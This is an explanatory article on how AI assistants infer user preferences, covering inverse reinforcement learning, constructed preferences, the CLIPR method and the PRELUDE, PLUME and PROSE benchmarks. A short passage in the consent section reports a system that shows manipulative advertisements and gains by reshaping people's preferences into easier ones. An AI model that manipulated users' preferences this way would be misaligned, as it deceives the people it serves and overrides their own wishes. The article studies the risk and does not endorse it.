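As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether they needed the user's profile and memories to answer the question. Averaged over the five models tested, the score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 52.9 to 90.8. The score for including useful options rose only from 35.1 to 43.2, and the score for resisting sycophancy rose from 12.0 to 40.3. Both final scores were about half of what the same models achieved with no information about the user. A model can fairly easily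 recognise that a police career has nothing to do with GDP, but it is harder to decide how far to use a relevant preference, such as the user's opinion of German idealism, when the user has asked for a fair assessment.

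## What can behaviour not settle about a person's preferences?

Even a model that reasons perfectly can be wrong about what a user wants, because people with different preferences sometimes behave exactly alike. Researchers encountered this problem long before language models, in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores how good each situation or action is, and trains a program to collect as much reward as possible. IRL instead looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour.

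### Many goals behind one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the main difficulty "degeneracy", which means that a large set of reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman has three rooms in a row and, wherever she starts, walks to the one on the right and stays there. If she pursues her goals perfectly, any of these reward functions could be hers:

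| Left room | Middle room | Right room | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | To be in the right-hand room |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | The same, on a larger scale |
| -1 | 0 | 0 | To stay out of the left-hand room |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |

The change of scale doesn't affect which rooms she prefers. An observer could find out whether she likes the right-hand room or dislikes the left-hand one by locking the right-hand room and seeing whether she still avoids the left. But nothing she does can rule out the constant reward. If all the rooms are worth the same to her, every possible behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero everywhere always fits what she does, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out. Like the summary "prefers clear writing", it doesn't distinguish her from other people.

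Ng and Russell therefore add rules that favour reward functions in which the observed action is much better than the next best one and the rewards are small and mostly zero. In the example, these rules select a liking for the right-hand room, because if the woman only disliked the left-hand room, stopping in the middle would be just as good. That is a sensible guess, but it would be wrong if she only wanted to avoid the left-hand room.

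Later methods allow for mistakes. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the most popular version of IRL belongs to a family of methods that assume people choose better options more often, but not always. In a simple form, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If leaving out a greeting is worth two units more to the researcher than including one, she leaves it out e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 88% of the time. Someone who didn't care would leave it out half the time, so five emails in a row without a greeting now count as evidence against indifference. But this works only if people's mistakes are random, because the method treats a mistake that someone makes every time as a strong preference.

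### Taste or lack of time?

Suppose a colleague always sends two-line emails. He may like short emails, or he may want to explain himself properly but not have the time. The emails alone don't show which. The difference matters when an assistant writes for him, because it can write a full page in seconds. If he keeps his emails short only to save time, an assistant that imitates them will leave out explanations he would like to include.

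If a man writes short emails on busy days, more emails from busy days won't show whether he prefers short emails or is just rushed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts by assigning both explanations equal probability, and that under either one he keeps 95% of his busy-day emails short. After 100 short emails from busy days, the two explanations are still equally likely. Emails from quiet days are much more informative. If he would still keep 95% of them short out of preference, but only 30% if he had merely been rushed, three short emails from quiet days make preference about 32 times as likely as rushing. But he may also have become so used to rushing that he writes short emails even on quiet days, against his own wishes. Habit predicts the same emails as preference does, so more emails can't distinguish the two.

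Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what he wants, and a planner *p*, which turns his wants into behaviour *π* and includes all his biases and limitations:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees only *π*. For any reward function at all, there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour. Three extreme explanations therefore fit everyone:

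- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he does it.
- He wants nothing, and acts from fixed habit.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and always picks the worst option by his own standards.

These explanations remain possible even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without any assumptions about the planner, for any policy an assistant follows, there is a possible reward function under which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

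### Why simplicity doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one that produces the behaviour alone. The explanation that the person acts from fixed habit requires almost nothing beyond that behaviour program, so it is close to the minimum length.

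A believable explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for an item, and a full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the habit explanation takes 1,010 bits and the believable one takes 1,200. If each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the habit explanation starts out 2¹⁹⁰ times as probable as the believable one.

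Simplicity can't even distinguish a believable explanation from its exact opposite. Let −*p* be a planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

A man who likes short emails and is good at getting what he wants behaves the same way as a man who hates them and reliably gets what he hates. Written as a formula, the second explanation needs only two more minus signs, one on his preferences and one on how he acts on them.

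This argument falls short of a proof in two ways. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also argue, without proving it, that believable explanations are longer than the degenerate ones. But even if the believable explanation were as short as the others, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

### Can a language model supply the missing assumptions?

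In practice, nobody believes that the colleague hates everything he does. People often agree when they explain each other's behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rationally they act. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number would let a system infer the rest from data. For example, we could assume that people usually move towards what they want and compromise more when they are busy. This would rule out the extreme explanations and make emails from quiet days informative about the colleague's preferences.

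A language model seems to have many such assumptions already. Its training text is full of people explaining their own and others' behaviour ("sorry for the short reply, I'm about to board"), and a model asked about the two-line emails would probably mention both taste and lack of time. This is an advantage over an IRL algorithm that starts with no knowledge of people. But the model's assumptions may still be wrong for this user. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a model may have picked up one culture's explanations. The same knowledge also makes it favour explanations that fit the typical person, so it may assume the colleague is busy when he has spent years learning to be brief.

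The form of the output can also hide the effect of circumstances on behaviour. PROSE stores only preferences, so if someone writes short emails because they have no time, it could easily store "keep emails very short". Its benchmark wouldn't reveal the error, because its synthetic users are never short of time.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help show what they wanted. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to please him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. We could tell which one she had if we could read her decision procedure and understood what its parts meant. For the colleague, the nearest equivalent is a record of his drafts, which contains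 information that the finished email doesn't. If he writes ten lines and cuts them to two, he probably likes brevity.

### Preferences that people construct as they choose

So far, the difficulty has been to find a preference that already exists. Research in psychology suggests that sometimes there isn't one. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people gave conflicting answers to questions that should have been equivalent. In one of them, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

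| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth an average of nine chips, and people chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the riskier one higher. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. This is probably because people start from the amount they could win when they set a price and don't adjust it enough for the odds, but focus more on the odds when they choose. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the right way to find out which bet they prefer.

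The effect also occurs outside gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to favour the option that is better on whatever they consider most important, perhaps because that choice is easiest to justify.

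If this carries over to writing, the method of collecting evidence could change the preferences a system finds. A researcher may choose between two drafts by their tone, but when she edits a draft, she may focus on its order and length. A system that learned from her choices and one that learned from her edits would then attribute different preferences to her, even though neither had made a mistake in inference.

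People probably don't construct every preference on the spot. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Economists also eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In their 2006 book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic likewise say that people sometimes construct their preferences. Someone who has written hundreds of reviews has had plenty of repetition, so her numbered lists are probably a stable habit. She is more likely to construct her preferences on the spot when she first asks an assistant to write a eulogy.

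The phrase "true preference" therefore has more than one meaning. For a synthetic user, it means the list in the prompt. For a person doing a familiar task, it can mean what she does consistently, however someone collects the evidence. For an unfamiliar task, it may only mean what she would accept after considering the alternatives and the reasons for them. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who study values should work "as architects", "not as archaeologists", helping to build a defensible position. On this view, a preference description for the eulogy is a proposal for the user to accept or change, and it makes little sense to score it against a preference she didn't have before reading it.

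### Learning by conversation

A system could ask the colleague whether he likes short emails or just lacks time to write longer ones. His answer is also behaviour, so the system has to assume that he knows his reasons and reports them honestly. That assumption is much weaker than the ones needed to infer his reasons from his emails, and asking him once may settle the question even though hundreds of emails can't.

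CLIPR, a method from Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, combines questions with later corrections. It is for requests that several actions would satisfy, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", and works as follows:

1. A language model reads about ten example requests and their possible actions, without knowing which actions the user would choose. It looks for differences between the options that the conversation hasn't covered, such as hot or cold.
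2. It asks the user about one of these differences. It repeats these two steps until it judges that it knows enough or reaches a limit, which was ten questions in the main experiments.
3. It turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."
4. The assistant chooses actions by these rules, and the user accepts each choice or names the one she wanted.
5. If accuracy falls unusually far below its average so far, the model can ask a follow-up question and revise the rules.
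6. CLIPR keeps the revision only if it does at least as well as the old rules on choices the user has already judged.

Basing the model's questions on example requests, rather than on its assumptions about what people care about, keeps them relevant to the assistant's work. But the model can still alter a preference when writing it down. In one conversation from the user study, someone asks for no caffeine after 2 p.m., and the model records the rule as no caffeine "after lunch".

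CLIPR triggers follow-up questions when performance drops, so it can miss rules that were poor from the start. It also checks with the user after the first batch of choices if the model rates this as worthwhile. After that, rules that are wrong 40% of the time may not trigger another question, because 60% accuracy is now the baseline and performance hasn't dropped below it.

Hyk and Saisubramanian also assume that preferences stay stable while the assistant is in use, and they designed the corrections to repair misunderstandings. CLIPR's last step can work against a user who changes her mind. If the researcher has accepted 20 numbered reviews and then stops numbering, the new rule fails on all 20, so CLIPR may reject it.

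### What CLIPR achieved

The main experiments used three sets of household tasks, four language models and synthetic users with fixed profiles. The table shows how often the assistant chose the preferred action:

| Tasks | No preferences | CLIPR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3% | 83.3% | 82.8%, examples with correct answers |
| Tidying a home | 28.0% | 47.8% | 44.4%, CIPHER |
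| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 67.1% | 60.3%, GATE |

GATE also asks open questions, but it puts the whole conversation in the prompt instead of writing rules. CLIPR beat it on all three sets, by 7 to 19 points, and Hyk and Saisubramanian take this as evidence for explicit rules. However, CLIPR also received corrections after it began work, and GATE did not, so rules may account for only part of the difference.

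To test the safeguard in the last step, the researchers had a synthetic user give misleading answers to the follow-up questions. CLIPR accepted 8 of the 33 resulting revisions. Its accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than that of a version without the safeguard.

In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, each participant used CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on kitchen tasks. With CLIPR and GATE, participants answered up to five questions at the start. On tasks like those in the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On less familiar tasks, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Participants also rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating.

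The same tasks had been easier with a synthetic user. GATE scored 100% on the familiar ones and CLIPR scored 94.6%. GATE could ask 15 questions in that test, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from real people, but the difference suggests that simulated conversations overstate how much a system learns from real ones. The study also scored every method against a fixed preference profile, so it shows how well CLIPR can recover known preferences through a conversation with a person. It is weaker evidence that CLIPR can find out what that person wants in her own kitchen.

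### Asking the right questions

How much an assistant learns about a person's preferences in conversation depends on what it asks. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested this with synthetic users who had up to three hidden preferences and revealed them only in answer to questions. The assistant had to answer a request or summarise a text, and could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. It produced an answer after each turn, and the conversation ended successfully once an LLM judge found that the answer satisfied every preference. The researchers also had the assistant play 20 Questions to guess a hidden object.

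Success rates ranged from 32% to 98% in the abstract, but from 20% to 50% in the detailed discussion of shopping advice with three preferences. With the same number of preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions. Medical needs may be easier to ask about than shopping tastes. Each topic had only ten users, and the models were already old or small in 2025, so the differences between topics are more informative than the success rates.

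One user was looking for restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini's questions covered cuisine, then price and atmosphere, and then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference on the third turn. Qwen2.5-7B's questions covered regions of India, dishes from one region and local festivals, and the preference emerged only on the fifth turn.

The conversations also include an unintended example of constructed preferences. The synthetic user's only hidden preference was to avoid spicy food, but it named Indian, Italian and Chinese food when GPT-4o-mini asked what cuisine it liked, and expressed curiosity about Maharashtra when Qwen asked about regions. It invented these tastes because it was asked. A person might do the same, and the assistant would have no way to tell such an answer from a lasting preference. Hyk and Saisubramanian avoided this in their simulations by forbidding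 the synthetic user to invent preferences, which makes the results cleaner but the users less like people.

Models sometimes failed even after finding a preference. Tsaknakis and colleagues report that the most common errors were neglecting or contradicting a preference later in the conversation and applying it only partially in the answer.

In a further test with summaries, the synthetic user saw a draft each turn and could comment on it instead of answering the assistant's question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 80% to 100% on news articles and from 64% to 100% on patents. A draft lets the user object to something the assistant did not ask about. But a synthetic user can check the draft against a written list of its preferences, while a person has to notice what is wrong without one. Tsaknakis and colleagues also consider this level of engagement impractical in ordinary use.

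### What each method costs the user

Watching a user work takes the least effort from her at first, because she only has to do her own work. Later she has to correct drafts based on wrong inferences, and she also has to let the system read her texts. Asking her about her preferences takes time before she benefits. It also depends on whether she can describe her habits, and in the DITTO experiments, the prompts participants wrote themselves did no better than examples of their work.

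Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often the answer will matter. Suppose the researcher takes 20 seconds to answer, the system would otherwise guess wrongly 30% of the time, and she spends a minute fixing each wrong guess. Her answer saves an average of 18 seconds per email, so by the second email it has saved more time than she spent giving it. For a kind of letter she writes once a year, the system should probably guess and let her edit.

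The effort CLIPR requires from a user is easy to underestimate. Hyk and Saisubramanian report that it needs up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, but that figure measures computation. The method assumes that the user accepts or corrects every decision. In the experiments, stored answers supplied most of this feedback, but a real user would have to give it herself and might soon stop.

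Checking the description takes her less effort than answering a series of questions, because recognising a wrong statement is easier than describing a habit from memory. But she may accept a plausible description too readily and is unlikely to notice what it leaves out. In the CLIPR study, 96.7% of participants agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences, but the assistant still chose wrongly in about one case in seven. In the experiments on films and moral dilemmas, people's corrections improved predictions only a little.

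These methods work best together. A system can infer as much as possible from existing work, then ask only when two explanations fit equally well and would lead to different drafts. The colleague would get one question about why his emails are short, and could then check a few lines describing his preferences. He wouldn't be asked about greetings, because his emails already settle that well enough for most purposes.

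### Consent

When a system asks a user questions, she knows it is learning about her, but she may not know this when it reads her emails in the background. She may have agreed to let it read an email to write a reply, without expecting it to draw conclusions about her character. It is therefore worth asking separately for permission to use a text and permission to infer preferences from it, especially since the user can't know in advance what a model will infer.

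Constructed preferences complicate consent. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher MacLean about doctors who inform patients of their options and leave the decision to them. If the way a doctor presents the options helps to create the patient's preference, the doctor can't claim merely to have respected it. MacLean thinks doctors should recognise their influence, avoid dominating patients and talk with them more thoroughly. An assistant that shows someone a description and asks "Is this you?" has a similar influence, though the stakes are usually much lower. It could reduce this influence by showing the evidence for each statement and offering a real alternative, such as "short because you like it" next to "short because you're busy".

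An assistant can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They show that a system trying to satisfy a person's preferences may gain by replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy, if it assigns some probability to the new preferences being genuine.

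A system that drafts a person's emails can unintentionally change the evidence it uses to infer her preferences. If the researcher accepts polite drafts that open with a greeting for six months because she is too busy to change them, validation against her sent emails will support "open with a greeting". She may have come to like greetings or only stopped deleting them. The system could give less weight to texts that began as its own drafts, but over time it would have fewer recent texts that she wrote alone.

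## How can anyone tell whether the inferred preferences are right?

An experimenter can compare the inferred preferences with the user's true ones, or check whether the assistant's work suits the user. The two checks often give different results.

Suppose the researcher wants her emailed reviews to open with the worst fault, leave out the greeting, number the other points and end with one emoji. A description that lists all four habits is correct, but an assistant given it may still write a greeting. Another description, "write like a senior reviewer typing notes on a phone", names none of her habits but could lead to an email that shows three of them. An assistant that imitates her old emails can write well without any description.

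### How PRELUDE scores an assistant

PRELUDE, the 2024 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, uses both checks. Its main measure is how much the user has to edit over 200 tasks:

total cost = sum of the edit distances between each draft and the user's final version

GPT-4 simulates the user in two stages. It first decides whether the draft satisfies the user's preferences, then edits the draft only if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues added the first stage because GPT-4 always changed something when told only to edit, even if the draft already satisfied the preferences.

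The second measure, accuracy, is the share of descriptions that are closer to the right set of preferences than to any other set. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails.

Gao and colleagues tested four versions of CIPHER, which differ in how they search for earlier tasks and how many they retrieve. On both summaries and emails, the version with the most accurate descriptions also required the most editing. For emails, that version was 49% accurate and required 12,634 tokens of editing, while the least accurate version, at 36%, required only 8,391. Each version had only three runs, so this doesn't show that accurate descriptions increase editing, but there is no sign that they reduced it.

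### What is wrong with PRELUDE?

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the preferences themselves. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five preference sets for summaries, so a description that mentions only brevity is partly right for most kinds of document. Some components, such as "skillful foreshadowing", are too vague to have much effect. The sets also range from six components for news articles to one for film reviews, "question answering style".

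Other components, such as "clear", match what a model does by default. On PRELUDE's emails, an assistant with no information about the user already scored 0.86 on PPCM, and one with the true preferences scored 1.57, which leaves only 0.71 for any method to gain. On PLUME's emails, the gap is 2.86.

The accuracy measure is unreliable under these conditions. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran PRELUDE's email task, an empty description was 25% accurate and no learning method did better, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to use one. PROSE's accuracy was 1%, which means its descriptions were nearly always closest to the wrong set of preferences, yet they reduced the average edit distance from 48 to 14.

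The editing procedure causes two further problems. Adequate drafts get no edits, so a better method can't score higher on them. A draft can also influence the person who edits it. In an example from the PROSE paper, a synthetic user wants an article about hot dogs summarised for young children. The assistant has wrongly inferred that the user likes questions and answers, and its draft opens with "What is a hot dog?" The user makes the language more childlike, with "yummy" toppings and "fun stuff", but keeps the questions. When the same user writes a summary from scratch, it contains no questions. A system that learned from the edited version could treat the remaining questions as confirmation of its wrong inference.

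Edit distance also depends heavily on chance differences in wording. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the hot dog article twice as a haiku and once as a single short sentence. The two haikus were 17 edits apart, but one of them was only 16 edits from the sentence. The PPCM distinguished the two formats, scoring both haikus 2 and the sentence -2.

### How PLUME avoids these problems

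PLUME keeps PRELUDE's documents and tasks but changes almost everything else:

| Problem in PRELUDE | Change in PLUME |
|---|---|
| Preferences overlap | Components are as distinct from one another as possible |
| Preferences match default behaviour | An assistant without the preferences should score poorly |
| Some sets are much larger than others | Every set has four components, with a shared structure within each task |
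| An adequate draft costs nothing | The system learns from every task unless the two texts match exactly, and a judge scores each component |
| Drafts influence the user | The user writes her own version without seeing the assistant's |
| The assistant has to guess the kind of document | Each kind has its own user, whom the assistant can identify |

For emails about a paper under review, PRELUDE's user wants a casual tone, positivity, clarity and a call to action. PLUME's user is the sharply critical reviewer described earlier. It is much easier to tell whether an assistant has discovered the preferences of PLUME's user.

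This makes PLUME less realistic. One PLUME user wants encyclopedia articles summarised as rhyming screenplays with modern slang and plenty of semicolons. Few people's tastes are so far from the default or so easy to recognise in a text, so a method that works on PLUME may miss subtler preferences. PLUME also no longer measures the user's effort. We can't tell from a PPCM of 1.5 whether the researcher would spend one minute or ten fixing the email. People who use an assistant do edit its drafts, so a system for everyday use will have to handle the influence that PLUME removes.

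### Do better descriptions lead to better writing?

If a benchmark's measures work, assistants with better descriptions should produce better texts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this by creating descriptions of known quality. A PLUME user has four true preference components, which can form 2⁴ = 16 subsets, from none of them to all four. The researchers gave each subset to a separate assistant, had it do the user's task with five random seeds, and scored both its description and its writing. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two scores:

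correlation = covariance of the two scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

A value of 1 means that the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. For edit distance, the correlation should be negative, because a lower distance is better. The results for summaries and emails together were:

| Measure of the description | PPCM, PLUME | Edit distance, PLUME | PPCM, PRELUDE | Edit distance, PRELUDE |
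|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | -0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | -0.15 | 0.48 | -0.43 |
| Similarity, rated by an LLM judge | 0.73 | -0.11 | 0.42 | -0.39 |
| Length | 0.71 | -0.21 | 0.37 | -0.31 |

Judged similarity and PPCM had the highest correlation, 0.73, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose them as PLUME's main measures. The correlation between judged similarity and edit distance was only -0.11.

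That contrast somewhat understates how useful edit distance is. In PLUME, it compares two texts written independently, which can differ in almost every word even if both follow the same preferences. In PRELUDE, the user starts from the assistant's draft and keeps much of its wording, and edit distance had a correlation of -0.43 with accuracy. The correlation weakened to -0.09 when the researchers had PRELUDE's user write from scratch. Edit distance is a moderately useful measure of how much someone changed a draft, but a poor way to compare separate texts.

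A bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that the length of a description predicted the PPCM almost as well as the judge's rating did, with a correlation of 0.71. This happened because the researchers built every description from true components only, so a longer description has fewer omissions. The average PPCM rises from -1.00 with no components to 1.83 with all four, or about 0.7 per component, and counting the components would be enough to predict much of that rise.

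The test shows that both measures detect missing preferences. It doesn't show how they score a component that is false, too general, or correct but differently worded, because none of the descriptions contained one. Inferred descriptions contain all three kinds. A stronger test would add false and reworded components to the subsets, which would make length a much worse predictor, and check whether the correlation still held.

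### Better writing without better descriptions

PROSE's results show why the choice of measure matters. Its descriptions were hardly more similar to the true preferences than CIPHER's (1.49 against 1.44, where the true preferences scored 3.87), yet its PPCM was 1.07 against CIPHER's 0.14. If similarity and PPCM increased in proportion between having no preferences and having the true ones, a gain of 0.05 in similarity would raise the PPCM by about 0.04. The actual increase was 0.93.

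The averages for each language model make the gap even clearer:

| Language model | Similarity, CIPHER | Similarity, PROSE | PPCM, CIPHER | PPCM, PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.11 | 0.90 | -0.17 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.62 | 1.59 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.54 | 1.58 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.49 | 1.91 | 0.14 | 1.35 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, PROSE's descriptions were less accurate than CIPHER's, but the writing improved by 0.84. Only GPT-4o improved clearly on both measures, and nearly all of its gain in similarity came from summaries.

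One explanation is that differently worded preferences, such as using hashtags and writing in the style of a tweet, can have similar effects. In the PREDICT paper, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore give more weight to the writing than to the description of the preferences. If they are right, PROSE has learned more about its users than the similarity scores suggest.

But the judge should have made some allowance for this, because its instructions in the PROSE experiments tell it to analyse how the preferences would affect a user's writing before it rates their similarity. A judge that followed them would give "use hashtags" at least partial credit.

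A second explanation is that the two measures treat false statements differently. The similarity judge can mark a description down for anything the user doesn't want, while the PPCM covers only the true components. With GPT-4o, PROSE's descriptions are nearly eight times as long as CIPHER's. If a description contains three true components and six false ones, the judge could correctly rate it only "slightly similar" to the truth (1 point out of 4), while an email based on it could still deserve a high PPCM score for showing all three true components.

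The published scores can't separate these explanations. To do that, someone would have to count how many of the true components each description conveys, regardless of wording, and how many of its statements are false. Until then, the evidence that PROSE improves the assistant's writing is better than the evidence for the abstract's claim that PROSE "more accurately infers nuanced human preferences".

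### When models play both the user and the judge

Most of the scores so far come from a language model rating work based on its own behaviour as the simulated user. In the PROSE experiments, GPT-4o plays the users, rates both the descriptions and the texts, and is also one of the four assistants. In PRELUDE, GPT-4 plays the user, decides whether each draft is satisfactory, edits it, and also powers every assistant. Only edit distance and accuracy are calculated by formula.

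This arrangement could hide a misunderstanding that all the roles share. Suppose GPT-4o classifies a courteous paragraph that calls the statistics "somewhat problematic" as sharp criticism. It writes such a paragraph as the user, the assistant imitates it, and GPT-4o, as the judge, rates the imitation as clearly sharp. The assistant gets a perfect score, even though the researcher with the blunt emails would want to rewrite the paragraph.

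Language models may also favour their own writing, though PLUME shows no sign of this. When all four assistants received the true preferences, GPT-4o's texts had an average PPCM of 1.83, and the other three models' averages were between 1.81 and 1.85. These similar scores don't rule out a shared misunderstanding, since models trained on similar text may well interpret "sharply critical" in similar ways.

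Human readers offer a partial check. Gao and colleagues had seven people compare pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one based on examples of past edits in 11 of 15 pairs (73.3%). Against summaries based on the true preferences, the paper gives CIPHER a win rate of 23.7%, which isn't possible with 15 pairs and may be a misprint for 26.7% (four wins). In a separate test, three people edited drafts and changed nothing in 60% of CIPHER's and 76.7% of those based on the true preferences. They therefore corrected almost a quarter of the drafts even when the assistant was given the true preferences. The assistant may have followed those preferences badly, or the people editing may have interpreted them differently.

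In both tests, however, as in the PROSE study's text comparisons, the experimenters gave participants a preference to work from. People replaced the LLM judge, but the user was still synthetic. Such tests can show that ordinary readers think a text fits a stated preference, but no participant was asked whether the system had understood their own preferences.

### A test with real users

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested the same system first with synthetic users and then with real ones. Their system, MyScholarQA, is a deep research tool, which searches the scientific literature and writes a long report with citations. It works in three steps:

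1. It reads papers that the user has selected and writes a profile of her, with claims about her knowledge, research style, writing style, positions and audience. Each claim cites the papers behind it.
2. When she asks a question, it proposes actions that would adapt the report to her, such as adding a section on a method she uses. It also proposes generic actions that don't depend on the profile.
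3. It writes the report using the actions she has approved and highlights the passages that carry them out.

For the offline test, the researchers paired 200 research questions from an existing benchmark with synthetic users. Each user was a set of at least three computer science papers by the same first author, chosen so that some users knew a lot about the question and others very little. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then applied most of the 16 measures. One of the researchers checked samples of the judge's answers and revised its instructions until the two agreed often enough. The final agreement was between 82% and 97% for most measures.

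MyScholarQA did well. Its reports had the best scores on three of five measures, ahead of other research tools, and the claims in its profiles were almost always consistent with the papers they cited. The results for four models that could write the profiles also show a tension between accuracy and detail:

| Model | Accurate claims | Specificity, from 1 to 5 | Words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
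| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 3.73 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.5% | 4.12 | 21.6 |
| o3 | 88.6% | 4.20 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 3.56 | 9.9 |

Specificity here means how much a claim would differ from one researcher to another. Among the first three models, the more specific the claims were, the more often they were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 did not fit this pattern, because its claims were both the least specific and the most often wrong. Balepur and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for the profiles, which made the most accurate claims but not the most specific ones.

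They then interviewed 21 computer science researchers who already used deep research tools. Each brought five papers and three questions, and spent 90 minutes correcting a profile, choosing actions and rating reports while thinking aloud. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. One of the authors reviewed all 1,044 judgments to find out what was wrong with the rest. A colleague checked 60 of them and agreed with 90%.

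### What the users objected to

The study identified nine common kinds of error. The last column gives each error's share of the complaints about that type of output:

| Output | Error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something to the user in general that is true of only some papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | States a convention of the field as if it were personal | 12.8% |
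| Profile | Draws a false contrast ("you are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Action | Narrows the report too much | 43.8% |
| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% |

Two of the profile errors are already familiar. One is over-inference, where the model applies a feature of one paper to everything a person does. The other is a generic preference, where the model presents a convention of the field as personal ("you enumerate contributions"). The second error occurred even though the researchers had told the model in the prompt never to mention conventions such as limitations sections or lists of contributions, and had asked for claims that wouldn't apply to many other authors.

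The prompt may have caused some of the false contrasts. It instructs the model to explain how the user differs from most researchers in her field wherever this isn't obvious. The model sees only her five papers, so it has to guess what most researchers do, and it may write a false contrast where a more generic description would have been accurate.

Balepur and colleagues say that their offline measures could not detect any of the nine errors, which seems too strong for some of them. The offline test had already found that personalised actions conflicted with the user's question more often than generic ones did, a sign that they might stray from it. It also scored specificity, and a claim that only describes a convention of the field should score low. But the measures were easier to satisfy than the users. The accuracy test, for example, checks whether a claim contradicts the papers it cites,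 so "you rely on interviews" passes if it cites the user's one paper that does, even though she knows that her other papers contain no interviews.

Participants rejected claims that were true of their work but unimportant to them, and turned down actions because they doubted the system could carry them out. A judge that reads only the papers has little chance of predicting these complaints, because they depend on knowledge the papers don't contain.

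The judge and the users differed most clearly over the actions. Given a synthetic user's profile, the judge chose the personalised actions over the generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In a preliminary study with five real users, people liked about 60% of each kind. Five users is a very small sample, and the tasks differed slightly, because the users decided which actions they wanted, while the judge could match them to the profile.

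### Could an LLM judge have predicted the complaints?

Once the researchers knew what people disliked, they tried to have language models detect it. They matched each output a user had rejected with two the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style to the rejected output. Four LLM judges received the material the user had seen, a definition of the error and six worked examples, and had to predict whether the user was satisfied.

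None of them did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Using fewer examples or leaving out the definitions didn't help. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to replace users with a judge, because the errors were known and clearly defined.

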